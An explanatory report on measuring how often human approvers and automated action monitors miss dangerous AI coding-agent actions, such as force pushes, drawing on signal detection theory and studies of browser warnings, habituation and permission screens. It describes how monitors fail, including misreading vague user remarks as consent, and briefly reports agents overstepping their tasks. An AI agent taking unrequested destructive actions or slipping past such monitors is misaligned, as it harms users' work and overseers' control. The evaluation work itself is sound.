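# How often human approvers miss dangerous AI agent actions, and how to benchmark automated monitors against them

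## What approvers decide and how their errors are counted

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code, calling outside services or sending messages to other agents. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, similarly defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus the software that gives the model its tools. Coding agents are the most common kind so far. They work on a programmer's computer, where they edit files, run commands and send the results to shared servers. Two well-known coding agents are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

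Such an agent can do damage, so its makers usually require a person to approve some of its actions. A permission prompt stops the agent until that person, the approver, allows or denies one proposed action. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) write in *Let the Agent Do It?* that these prompts usually appear when the agent is about to run a command, change a file or access an outside resource. According to Anthropic's documentation, the prompt in Claude Code shows the proposed action, followed by the user's options.

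During 2026 the developers began to have action monitors answer approval requests. These are automated systems that review an agent's proposed actions and can block them. OpenAI describes its monitor, Auto-review, as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent's limits stay the same, but a second AI agent decides whether it may cross them, instead of a person.

When a team tracks its code in Git, the standard program for recording versions of code, an agent can use `git push` to upload its new work to the team's shared copy. If the work turns out to be bad, a colleague can undo it because the older versions are still there. Adding one word to the command, as in `git push --force`, replaces the shared history with the agent's version and can remove work that colleagues have added to it in the meantime. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's monitor by default allows ordinary pushes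 within the user's current repository and blocks forced ones.

A user who has asked for a force push wants it to go through, and Auto-review approves nominally risky actions that the user has explicitly requested (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). The approver therefore has to judge both what the command would do and whether the user wanted it. The second judgment seems to be harder for monitors. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in most of the failures its staff examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said, such as "Clean up the PR", as consent. A dangerous action is therefore one that the approver should deny by the standard of the study in question, and those standards differ.

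### Four outcomes and four rates

| | Approver denies | Approver allows |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous action** | Hit | Miss |
| **Harmless action** | False alarm | Correct approval |

The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that the approver allows. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the approver denies. Developers often use other terms. Anthropic reports these as false-negative and false-positive rates, and OpenAI reports recall, or the hit rate, which is one minus the miss rate.

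Two further figures describe the whole stream of prompts. Prevalence is the share of reviewed actions that are dangerous. The approval rate is the share of all prompts that the approver allows, dangerous and harmless together. It is the easiest of the four to collect, since a product's logs already contain it, and it is not an error rate. It mixes the other three:

approval rate = prevalence × miss rate + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

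Suppose an agent produces 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are dangerous. One reviewer reads every prompt and denies all 10 dangerous ones, plus 20 harmless ones out of caution. A second denies 3% of prompts at random without reading them. A third allows everything.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer | Allows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions denied, of 10 | 10 | 0.3 on average | 0 |
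| Harmless actions denied, of 990 | 20 | 29.7 on average | 0 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Miss rate | 0% | 97% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.0% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Decisions that are correct | 98% | 96% | 99% |

The careful and the random reviewer have the same approval rate, although the random one has about a three in four chance of letting all ten dangerous actions through. The bottom row is arguably worse, because ranking these reviewers by their share of correct decisions would put the one who never denies anything first.

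If 1% of actions are dangerous and an approver approves 97% of all actions, the false-alarm rate must be between about 2% and 3%, but the miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The approval rate implies a minimum miss rate above zero only when dangerous actions outnumber denials. For example, if 10% of actions were dangerous, an approver who approved 97% of all actions would miss at least 70% of the dangerous ones.

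Real approval rates are about this high. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) takes this as a sign of reflexive clicking, but grants that most prompts are probably for safe commands. The same rate could therefore come from careful users who see few dangerous requests. Approval rates are no more informative about monitors. Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests in a sample of OpenAI's internal traffic, while Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, reports that its monitor blocks around 4%. This difference doesn't show that Cursor's monitor catches more dangerous actions.

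Approval rates also use different denominators. In an illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, Codex took 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent needs no permission. The other 720 went to the monitor, which denied seven. The approval rate is 99% for the actions sent to the monitor, or 99.93% if the sandboxed actions are included.

### Telling good judgment from readiness to deny

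An approver can catch more dangerous actions by understanding commands better or by denying more actions of every kind. Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s, separates the two. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) mentions its use in medical diagnosis, jury verdicts and factory inspection. *Many phish in the 𝒞* notes that researchers have also used it to model how people respond to phishing.

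The theory treats each prompt as leaving the approver with some degree of suspicion. Dangerous actions arouse more suspicion on average, but the degree varies from one action to the next, so that some harmless actions look worse than some dangerous ones. The approver denies whenever suspicion passes a certain threshold, the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion for dangerous and for harmless actions, in standard deviations. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to AI models deciding when to act, gives the usual estimates for d′ and for the criterion, c:

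d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the middle, that has a proportion p of the area under the bell curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1. Similarly, z(0.16) is about −1 and z(0.98) is about 2.

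A d′ of 0 means that the approver cannot tell dangerous from harmless at all. A negative c means a readiness to deny, and a positive c a reluctance. (The vocabulary is a trap here. Signal detection theorists call an observer with a positive c conservative, whereas Anthropic calls its monitor conservative because it withholds approval unless the user has clearly authorised the action.)

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science has an example about memory for faces whose numbers also work for approvers. Suppose one approver denies 84% of dangerous actions and 16% of harmless ones, and another denies 98% and 50%. On a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless actions, the first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, but d′ is 2 for both. The first could reach the second's denial rates by becoming more suspicious, without getting any better at telling dangerous actions from harmless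 ones.

Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that the usual cause is a change in the criterion, which calls for different remedies than a loss of sensitivity. An automated reviewer's criterion can change too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error. They varied only how elaborately the recommending assistant described its own checking and whether the customer reviews supplied as evidence named the restaurant they were about. The models caught nearly all the errors throughout, from 99.3% with no description to 100% with the most elaborate. But the most susceptible model went from wrongly rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, which a test that counted only caught errors would not have shown.

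A test therefore needs harmless items as well as dangerous ones. An approver who denied every prompt would score perfectly on a test of only dangerous commands. The encyclopedia calls this kind of one-sided testing a surprisingly common mistake.

In the 1,000-prompt example, the random reviewer has a d′ of 0 and a c of about 1.9. The careful reviewer catches all 10 dangerous prompts, and z is infinite for a hit rate of 100%. The standard correction subtracts half an item, which lowers the hit rate to 9.5 out of 10, or 95%, and gives a d′ of about 3.7. If the reviewer had caught 100 out of 100 dangerous prompts, the same correction would give a d′ of about 4.6, so the score depends substantially on how many dangerous prompts the test includes.

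There is also a more basic difficulty. d′ is independent of the criterion only if suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of action, and a plain allow-or-deny test cannot check this. In baggage screening the assumption fails. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, reanalysed an experiment in which 31 professional screeners judged 128 X-ray images, half of them with a prohibited item, under normal instructions and under instructions to call out more readily. Their d′ fell when they called out more readily, though their eyesight and training were the same. A likely reason is that prohibited items vary in difficulty, which widens their curve. Dangerous commands probably vary at least as much as knives and guns do. For unequal widths there is an adjusted measure,

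dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

where s is the width of the harmless curve divided by that of the dangerous one. Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting it with s = 0.5 alongside d′.

A better solution is to ask reviewers how confident they are. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), a study of people checking a face recognition system's matches, had them answer on a scale from −3 (certainly different people) to 3 (certainly the same person) and computed hit and false-alarm rates at six thresholds. This makes it possible to compare people with an algorithm across its whole range of settings. Ordinary permission prompts give only one pair of rates. When a person and a monitor differ greatly in how often they deny, comparing both raw rates is safer than relying on d′.

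### Why the miss rate is hard to observe

All of these measures require someone to know which actions were dangerous, and in ordinary use nobody does, partly because dangerous actions are rare. Of 998,481 tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its customers' traffic, a Claude model estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, and even an irreversible action can be harmless, such as an email to a customer. Estimating a miss rate to within ten percentage points either way takes about 100 dangerous prompts. If 1% of prompts are dangerous, someone would have to judge about 10,000 to find that many.

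The actions also come without labels. Anthropic had only 52 real cases of its agent overstepping when it published its first results for the Claude Code monitor, because for each case the agent had to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone had to capture and label it. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or a later check had flagged it. If an employee approved a dangerous action and nobody noticed afterwards, the set could not include it.

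Approvers mostly learn that they missed a dangerous action when harm follows, and asking them how carefully they review is of limited use. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of 107 software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. These answers reflect what respondents believe about their own attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with 36 people who supervised a coding agent, participants were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure.

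Researchers have three ways around this. One is to plant a known dangerous item among ordinary ones. Airports do this routinely, using software that projects stored images of weapons onto the X-rays of real bags, partly because screeners would otherwise almost never find out how well they are doing. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. In the same study, 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images, and 34% looked unrealistic in some way, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener who learns to spot the fakes will score higher on them than on real weapons. Planting also makes threats less rare, which can change how people respond.

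A retrospective audit reviews real decisions, so it doesn't need fake actions. Anthropic did this with Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, using a model to grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The audit covered only sessions that the company's safety pipeline had already flagged, so it can compare manual approval with the monitor among those sessions but cannot give a miss rate for either. Any errors the grading model makes also affect the results.

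In a controlled experiment, the researchers write the actions themselves, so they know the right answers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used seven actions that overstepped the agent's task and compared how often people approved them under different permission systems. Such experiments are artificial because participants have none of their own files at stake and the experimenter sets how often dangerous actions appear.

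Monitors are easier to test, but their two error rates tend to come from different data. OpenAI measured Auto-review's approvals on real traffic and its recall on synthetic data, because the real traffic contains too few dangerous cases. A d′ computed from these two rates would not describe performance on any actual stream of prompts.

### Whose accuracy to compare with

A monitor that replaces a human approver can be compared with an idealized baseline or a realistic one. The idealized baseline is an attentive, informed approver who reads every prompt, with assumed error rates. The realistic baseline is the error rates of typical approvers, measured under working conditions. Anthropic has used both. Its first account of the Claude Code monitor described it as a substantial improvement for people who had switched prompts off, but arguably a step back for anyone who had been "manually approving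 every action carefully". By August 2026 the company was testing whether the monitor was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion, since a monitor that misses 10% of dangerous actions is safer than approvers who miss half of them but less safe than approvers who miss 1%.

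## Browser security warnings and habituation

Web browsers asked people to approve risky steps long before AI agents did, and browser makers can collect data on millions of responses. When a browser suspects that a page is dangerous, it covers the page with a warning, and the user either leaves or clicks through. The share of warnings that users click through, known as the click-through rate, is an approval rate. On its own it is a poor measure of errors, but for some kinds of warning it is very close to a miss rate.

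### Click-through rates in Chrome and Firefox

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) measured how users responded to 25,405,944 warnings in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox during May and June 2013. The users had agreed to share usage statistics and were browsing on their own computers, so they had real passwords and files at stake.

Browsers show malware warnings for sites that try to infect the visitor's computer, and phishing warnings for sites that imitate others to steal passwords. A certificate warning, which the literature usually calls an SSL warning, appears when the browser cannot confirm that it has a private connection to the right site. The site's certificate, a digital proof of identity, may have expired, carry the wrong name or come from an issuer that the browser doesn't trust.

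| Warning | Browser | Warnings recorded | Clicks needed to proceed | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Firefox | 2,163,866 | 1 | 7.2% |
| Malware | Chrome | 6,040,082 | 2 | 23.2% |
| Phishing | Firefox | 100,004 | 1 | 9.1% |
| Phishing | Chrome | 386,350 | 2 | 18.0% |
| Certificate | Firefox | 10,976 | 3 | 33.0% |
| Certificate | Chrome | 16,704,666 | 1 | 70.2% |

The rates are for each browser's standard version, except that the Firefox certificate rate comes from people who were testing a pre-release version.

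The browsers differed most on certificate warnings. Firefox's warning had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title, and it took three clicks to bypass, while Chrome's took one. The extra clicks probably made little difference. People clicked through Chrome's malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox's, even though Chrome's took one more click. On Firefox's certificate warning, 84% of the users who made the first two clicks also made the third.

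Some of the 37-percentage-point gap between Chrome and Firefox may come from which warnings were counted rather than how people reacted. On some sites with important private data, such as PayPal, Chrome offered no way past the warning, and Akhawe and Felt left such warnings out of the rate. These warnings made up 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings but 1% of Firefox's. If Chrome users would have heeded all of them when given a choice, leaving them out could explain up to 15 points of the gap.

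Firefox also remembered a user's decision to trust a site, whereas Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Suppose someone leaves one site after a warning, but ignores the warning for another and visits it nine times. Their click-through rate would be 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. An AI agent that remembers approvals would lower its users' approval rate in the same way, even if they were no more careful.

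*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes a more direct test of the design. When Google briefly showed Chrome users a version of the Firefox certificate warning, the share who heeded it rose from about 30% to 44%. Felt and colleagues estimate that design accounts for a third to a half of the difference between the browsers in how often users heeded warnings.

Of the Chrome users who clicked through a certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. Users opened the "Help me understand" link on only 1.6% of these warnings. They clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted issuer but 57.4% of those about an expired certificate, so at least some of them must have been responding to the specific error. Untrusted issuers were also the most common error and the one people clicked through fastest. Akhawe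 and Felt take this as a sign of warning fatigue, though they also suggest that an expired certificate may surprise people because the site used to work.

The browser data give little evidence that technical skill will protect programmers, the usual approvers of coding agents' actions. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. People on Chrome's nightly test version clicked through 54.8% of malware warnings, compared with 23.2% on the standard version. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may be less averse to risk. However, they inferred skill from the choice of software, and the pattern is uneven, since Linux users clicked through Chrome's malware warnings less often than Windows users did.

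### Which click-throughs were mistakes

Both browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from Google's Safe Browsing list, which had so few false entries that Akhawe and Felt treat them as negligible. Nearly every warning therefore concerned a dangerous page, so the approval rate, here the click-through rate, is almost the same as the miss rate. Even if 1% of Chrome's malware warnings had been false, a click-through rate of 23.2% would imply a miss rate between 22.4% and 23.4%. Users probably missed between 7% and 23% of these dangerous pages, depending on the browser and the type of warning.

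This is a favourable case for human judgment because an automated system had already identified the danger and the warning urged people to leave. An approver of AI agent actions usually gets no such verdict and sees much the same prompt for safe and dangerous commands.

Certificate warnings, by contrast, have many harmless causes, though they can also reveal a real attack in which someone intercepts the connection between the user and the site. Felt's slides, also titled *Improving SSL warnings*, list wrong computer clocks, Wi-Fi log-in pages and antivirus software among the harmless causes. According to earlier work that Akhawe and Felt cite, faulty configuration triggered false warnings on 20% of the thousand most popular sites with encrypted connections.

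Someone who clicks past one of these false warnings has approved correctly. The telemetry could not separate attacks from harmless errors, so nobody can calculate the miss rate from these data.

People also disagree about what users should do when a warning is false. Some think warnings should always discourage clicking through, because this pressures site owners to fix their certificates. Others think a good warning gives users enough information to recognise a false alarm and carry on, so the ideal click-through rate for false warnings would be 100%. Akhawe and Felt aim for 0% because they think users should heed valid warnings and browsers should stop showing false ones.

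### Laboratory results and redesigned warnings

The field rates were surprising because laboratory studies had found much worse behaviour. In *Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009), 100 participants saw certificate warnings while looking up information online. According to Akhawe and Felt, 90% of those using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 clicked through to their bank's website, compared with 55% of those using Firefox 3. On a library website, the rates were 95% for Firefox 2, 100% for Internet Explorer 7 and 60% for Firefox 3. The design of the warning clearly mattered, and the importance of the site made a smaller difference.

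These rates are probably too high. In a replication by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, 80% of Firefox 3.5 users clicked through, but more than 40% of all participants said the laboratory had influenced them, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task. In an earlier experiment by Schechter and colleagues, 53% of 57 participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website. The rate was 36% among those who entered their own passwords instead of playing a role. An experiment in which participants approve actions on someone else's files could have the same bias.

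Felt and colleagues redesigned Chrome's certificate warning with the aim that people would understand it, or at least obey it. They removed the technical terms and lowered the reading level from eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh. They also made the safe choice a bright blue button and put the link for proceeding behind another link marked "Advanced".

The new text did little to improve understanding. Felt and colleagues compared it with the text of four existing warnings, using 7,537 responses to one-question surveys. One question asked whether ignoring the warning while checking email might let in malware or let a hacker read the email. The hacker was the correct answer, and 49.2% of respondents chose it with the new text, compared with 37.7% with Chrome's old text. Guessing would have scored 50%. Another question asked what a hacker could see if someone ignored the warning on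 Bank of America's site. With either text, only 18% correctly chose bank statements, while most chose "all of the above". Whichever text they saw, people had some sense of when a warning was likely to be real, since they rated an attack as more likely on a banking site than on a film site.

For behaviour, they ran a controlled experiment on pre-release Chrome users in June and July 2014, with between 4,000 and 4,700 warnings for each version:

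| Text | Design | Share of warnings heeded |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

Almost all of the gain came from the design. Google released the grey version in August 2014, and the share of warnings that ordinary users heeded rose from 37% to 62%. The share was still 61% several months later, so novelty doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

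In signal detection terms, this looks more like a change in criterion than in sensitivity. Users became readier to leave, but there is no evidence that they got better at telling attacks from harmless errors. Felt and colleagues could not test this because they did not know which warnings were real. More caution is worthwhile when users lose little by leaving a harmless page. It is less obviously worthwhile with an AI agent, because every harmless action the approver denies delays work the user wanted.

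Browser makers have kept changing their warnings since then. Mozilla redesigned Firefox's security messages around 2019, again to help users understand and follow them, but also to keep people who met these errors from switching to another browser. Browser makers also have to decide how long to remember that a user has overridden a certificate warning. Weinberger and Felt (2016) found four different policies among eight major browsers. They tested six policies in a field experiment lasting several months, looking for a way to avoid repeated warnings without making one mistake permanent. The 2013 rates therefore reflect responses to those particular designs, and today's rates may well be different.

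### How repetition weakens attention

Habituation is one of the simplest forms of learning, found even in single-celled protozoa. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) explains it with a theory from neurobiology, in which the brain forms a mental model of a warning the first time someone sees it. When the warning appears again, the brain automatically and unconsciously compares it with this model. If they match, the response weakens, and the person relies on the model instead of looking closely. The model grows stronger with each repetition but fades with time away from the warning, so some attention returns. Changing the warning's appearance also brings attention back, because the warning no longer matches the model.

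On this account, people who click without reading may never have decided to stop reading, so they are not necessarily careless.

Anderson and colleagues had earlier measured habituation with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres fell sharply after the second exposure to a warning and kept falling. They ran only a single session, so they could not test whether attention recovers overnight.

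Vance, Kirwan and colleagues therefore scanned 15 people aged 19 to 29 for half an hour at the same time each day, on five consecutive days, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The participants saw 40 images of security warnings. For each participant, 20 of the images stayed the same and appeared four times a day. The other 20 changed each time they appeared, by gaining a symbol or a red background, or by jiggling or zooming. Anderson and colleagues had tried twelve such variations, and these four had held attention best.

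Brain activity and eye fixations dropped after the second exposure and fell further during the week. Attention recovered somewhat between days, but not enough to make up for the decline. The changing warnings held attention better throughout the five days.

The study's sample size was based on a pilot that estimated the effect of repetition at a partial eta squared of 0.7, meaning that repetition accounted for about 70% of the variation in response after setting aside the other measured factors. That is a very large effect, though small pilots often overestimate effects. The effect is on attention rather than errors, since participants were looking at pictures of warnings in a scanner and had nothing to protect.

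Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) added a three-week field experiment to *Tuning Out Security Warnings* to test whether behaviour follows attention. Participants installed apps on their own mobile devices. Some saw permission warnings that always looked the same, and others saw warnings whose appearance changed. The share of warnings that people heeded fell substantially over the three weeks in the first group. In the second group, it fell more slowly and was still high at the end. According to *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), a summary from the researchers' university by the BYU Marriott School of Business, people heeded warnings "20 percent more of the time" when the appearance changed, which could mean 20 percentage points or a fifth more.

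The field experiment is better evidence about approvals than the brain scans, because people were making real choices on their own devices. It doesn't settle why they stopped heeding warnings. After three weeks of installing apps without visible harm, they may have stopped noticing the warnings or concluded that the risk was small. A new colour or animation would mainly help if they had stopped noticing. Largely the same researchers ran the brain-imaging studies and the field experiment, so a replication by a different team would be useful.

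### Designs that force people to look

A permission prompt for a coding agent has a fixed layout in which little changes except the proposed action. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) studied the similar problem of how to make people notice the one piece of text in a dialog that matters. They ran three experiments on designs they called attractors, with different participants for each design. Some attractors were purely visual, while others temporarily blocked the risky option to redirect the user's attention to the important information. According to Felt and colleagues' summary of this line of work, such small hurdles improved people's decisions about whether to install software.

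Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed paid participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk the same dialog many times in quick succession, then changed its message. Only 14% immediately recognised the change, according to the review of earlier research in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. A follow-up study, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), compared four frequencies of exposure and found that the share who immediately recognised the change fell by a factor of three as the frequency increased.

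If failing to notice the new text at once counts as a miss, 86% of participants missed it. That is far above the 7% to 23% for malware warnings, but the conditions were very different. The malware warnings appeared rarely, filled the screen and concerned the user's own computer, while the experimental dialog appeared repeatedly, looked ordinary and had little at stake. Permission prompts share features of both. They may appear many times in an hour, as the dialog did, but a mistake can destroy the approver's own work.

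Making warnings harder to click through gives mixed results. In the browser telemetry, extra clicks made no visible difference, and Akhawe and Felt suspect that people decide once and then click as often as they have to. Felt and colleagues, drawing on that study and a later field experiment, estimate that hiding the unsafe choice makes people heed warnings 2% to 15% more, depending on how complex the extra steps are. A simple alternative is to stop people from clicking by muscle memory. When Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007) randomised the position of the option buttons in a security warning, participants ignored it less often in risky situations. The researchers attributed this to reduced habituation but did not measure habituation directly.

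### How much habituation explains

People who ignore warnings sometimes blame habituation. In a laboratory study by Krol and colleagues (2012), 81% of participants ignored a download warning, and 56% of those said afterwards that they did so because they see warnings every day.

Reeder and colleagues (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users why they had heeded or ignored real warnings they had just encountered. The reasons were many and varied with the context, and no single failure, such as habituation, dominated. The researchers concluded that further progress would require correcting many smaller misunderstandings.

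This result is limited as evidence against habituation because people cannot report a process they are unaware of. Someone who clicks automatically and is then asked why will probably come up with a reason. Even so, the finding is plausible for browsers, because their warnings are rare. Felt and colleagues report that most Chrome users saw at most one certificate warning a month. That leaves weeks for attention to recover, whereas participants in the brain-imaging study saw each warning four times a day.

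Coding agents can ask for permission far more often than that, so habituation should matter more for their approvers. In an experiment with 1,053 testers of Claude Code, detection did fall over a coding session. This can happen even when the prompts differ. Sunshine and colleagues observed that participants remembered how they had responded to earlier warnings and did the same with new ones, even when the risk was different. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) suggests that people who have learned to dismiss everyday notifications may also dismiss any warning that looks like one.

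## Consent dialogs and app permission screens

Companies use consent dialogs to ask for something they want, such as a visitor's browsing data or a phone's location. There is usually no attacker, and no list of dangerous sites that could be used to judge whether accepting is a mistake. People may also disagree about whether they want the same app, such as a weather app, to read their location.

Researchers therefore look for two other kinds of error. People may agree to something they don't understand, or they may get a result that goes against their preferences. One can happen without the other, since someone who accepts without reading may still be happy with the outcome. Researchers can label malware in advance because it is dangerous to anyone who lets it in, but to label a data request as unwanted they have to ask the user, whose answer may depend on when and how they ask.

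People who approve AI agents' actions can make two kinds of mistake. Approving a command that sends passwords to a stranger is much like approving malware. But whether a force push is right depends on whether the user wanted it, so a mistake about one is more like a mistake about consent.

### How the dialog changes the answer

In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested 12 versions of a consent dialog, in a 2 × 2 × 3 design, on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Among other things, they varied how polite the text was and whether the button labels presented the decision as voluntary. Both polite requests and voluntary-sounding buttons made people less likely to consent, although social psychologists had found that polite requests win more agreement.

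Böhme and Köpsell argue that people have clicked through so many software licence agreements that they blindly accept whatever looks like one. Politeness probably has a small positive effect, but it also makes a dialog look less like a licence agreement, which mattered more. They used response time and whether people opened the online help to separate careful answers from automatic ones, but both are indirect signs of attention. The higher acceptance rate also doesn't prove that more people made a mistake, because some may have wanted to accept.

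Experiments on cookie banners can be used to roughly quantify the mistakes. European law requires websites to get consent before storing cookies that aren't technically necessary, many of which track what people do online. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) tested the eight most common banner designs on 40 people. Removing the opt-out button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Offering more detailed choices on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. It made no difference whether the notice was a banner or blocked the whole page.

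If people's wishes about tracking don't depend on where the opt-out button is, the error rates of the designs with and without it must add up to at least 22%. At least one design therefore went against people's wishes in 11% or more of cases, but this calculation doesn't show which was worse. It also assumes that people who would rather refuse care enough to make an extra click.

In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues ran three experiments over four months with 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. Visitors accepted more often when they could only say yes or no than when they had to choose among categories of cookies. Highlighting one option or pre-ticking boxes also had a large effect. *Cookie Disclaimers* (Berens, Dietmann and colleagues, 2022) found no significant difference between a highlighted "accept" button and two equal buttons, but the wording of the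 "reject" button did matter.

The evidence that hiding the alternatives affects people's choices is more consistent. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024), in *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, used a browser extension to randomise the cookie dialogs people saw during their normal browsing. Even without manipulative designs, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. The most effective manipulation was putting the other options behind an extra click. Google used the same technique to steer people towards the safe choice when it hid the link for proceeding past Chrome's certificate warning.

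How often users approve a request depends partly on the dialog's design. Two coding agents could have very different approval rates because one of them makes denial harder, even if their users want the same things.

### Whether people read and understood Android permissions

Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions on the last screen before installation. The user could accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) measured whether people read and understood this list by surveying 308 Android users online and interviewing 25 others.

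To measure attention, the survey asked what people had looked at before their last installation, and 17.5% chose permissions from a list of options. Because people may exaggerate their caution in a survey, the interviewers also watched participants install a coupon app on their own phones, without mentioning permissions beforehand. After each participant passed the permission screen, the interviewers asked what had been on it. Of the 24 people they could classify, four (17%) had looked at the permissions, ten had not looked but knew the list was there, and ten did not know it existed. With so few people, the true share who look at permissions could be from 5% to 37%, but the close agreement with the survey makes 17% more believable.

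Comprehension was also poor. Each survey respondent answered three questions, drawn at random from eleven, about what a permission would let an app do. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. By that standard, respondents got 21% right on average, and only eight of 302 (2.6%) got all three right, though 53% of answers included at least one correct option.

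The screen caused some of the confusion. The permission to call phone numbers directly appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money". About 35% of respondents correctly thought the permission let an app place calls, but 32% thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card.

Familiarity with an app didn't help much. When interviewees explained the permissions of an app they had recently used, they got an average of 39% right. Only nine of the 25 correctly said whether the app could send text messages without their knowledge, which is no better than guessing.

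These figures describe how people decided, so they don't show that 83% of installations were errors. Many of those who ignored the list may have been content with the app they got. Refusing an app because of its permissions also doesn't show that someone understood them. Of the five interviewees who gave details of a time they had refused an app for this reason, one could not correctly describe any permission of the app they were asked about.

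### Comparing first-use prompts with a classifier

Android 6.0 began asking for permission when an app first tried to use a certain kind of data, then applied the answer to all of that app's later requests for the same data. This policy, which researchers call ask-on-first-use, can produce errors even when the user answers carefully. For example, someone may reasonably let a map app see their location while driving but not want it to track them for the rest of the day. Standing rules that let an AI agent repeat an approved kind of command carry a similar risk.

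In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified phones for a week to study what access they would have wanted apps to have. The phones took occasional screenshots when an app requested sensitive data, because the researchers worried that asking about privacy during the week would change people's behaviour. Afterwards, the researchers showed participants these screenshots, told them what the app had accessed and asked whether they would have prevented it.

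Participants wanted to block 35% of the 423 requests with screenshots. The share was 29% when the app was visible and 43% when it was running unseen. When the same person judged two requests by the same app for the same permission, the two answers matched only 51.3% of the time, which suggests that a single answer is a poor guide to later ones. The answers matched 83.5% of the time when the app's visibility was also the same.

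These results suggested that software might predict people's decisions better than a rule that repeats their first answer. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues tested this with 131 people, who used modified phones for an average of 32 days. About once a day, the phone asked whether the user would have allowed a request that an app had just made. The researchers used the 4,224 answers as ground truth. Participants knew their answers would not affect the app.

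The researchers then simulated ask-on-first-use by checking each person's first answer for a given app and permission against their later answers. They compared this with a classifier that predicted each answer from information such as the type of permission, whether the app was visible and how often the person had denied similar requests.

| | Ask-on-first-use | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Median error rate | 15.4% | 7.8% |
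| Unwanted requests allowed, as a share of all decisions | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| Median error rate for people whose answers varied | 35.5% | 24.6% |
| Median error rate for people who nearly always gave the same answer | 6.7% | 0.8% |

The figures in the second row are shares of all decisions, not of unwanted requests, so they are not miss rates. Participants wanted to deny 60% of the requests they judged. If the same was true of the decisions in the comparison, the miss rates were about 17% for ask-on-first-use and 7% for the classifier, and the false-alarm rates were about 13% and 9%. The classifier therefore seems to have been better at distinguishing unwanted requests from wanted ones, not just more likely to deny.

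A later version of the classifier started with what it had learned from other users, then used the new user's answers to first-use prompts. After 12 prompts, about as many as ask-on-first-use needed, its error rate was 3.2%, lower than the earlier version's.

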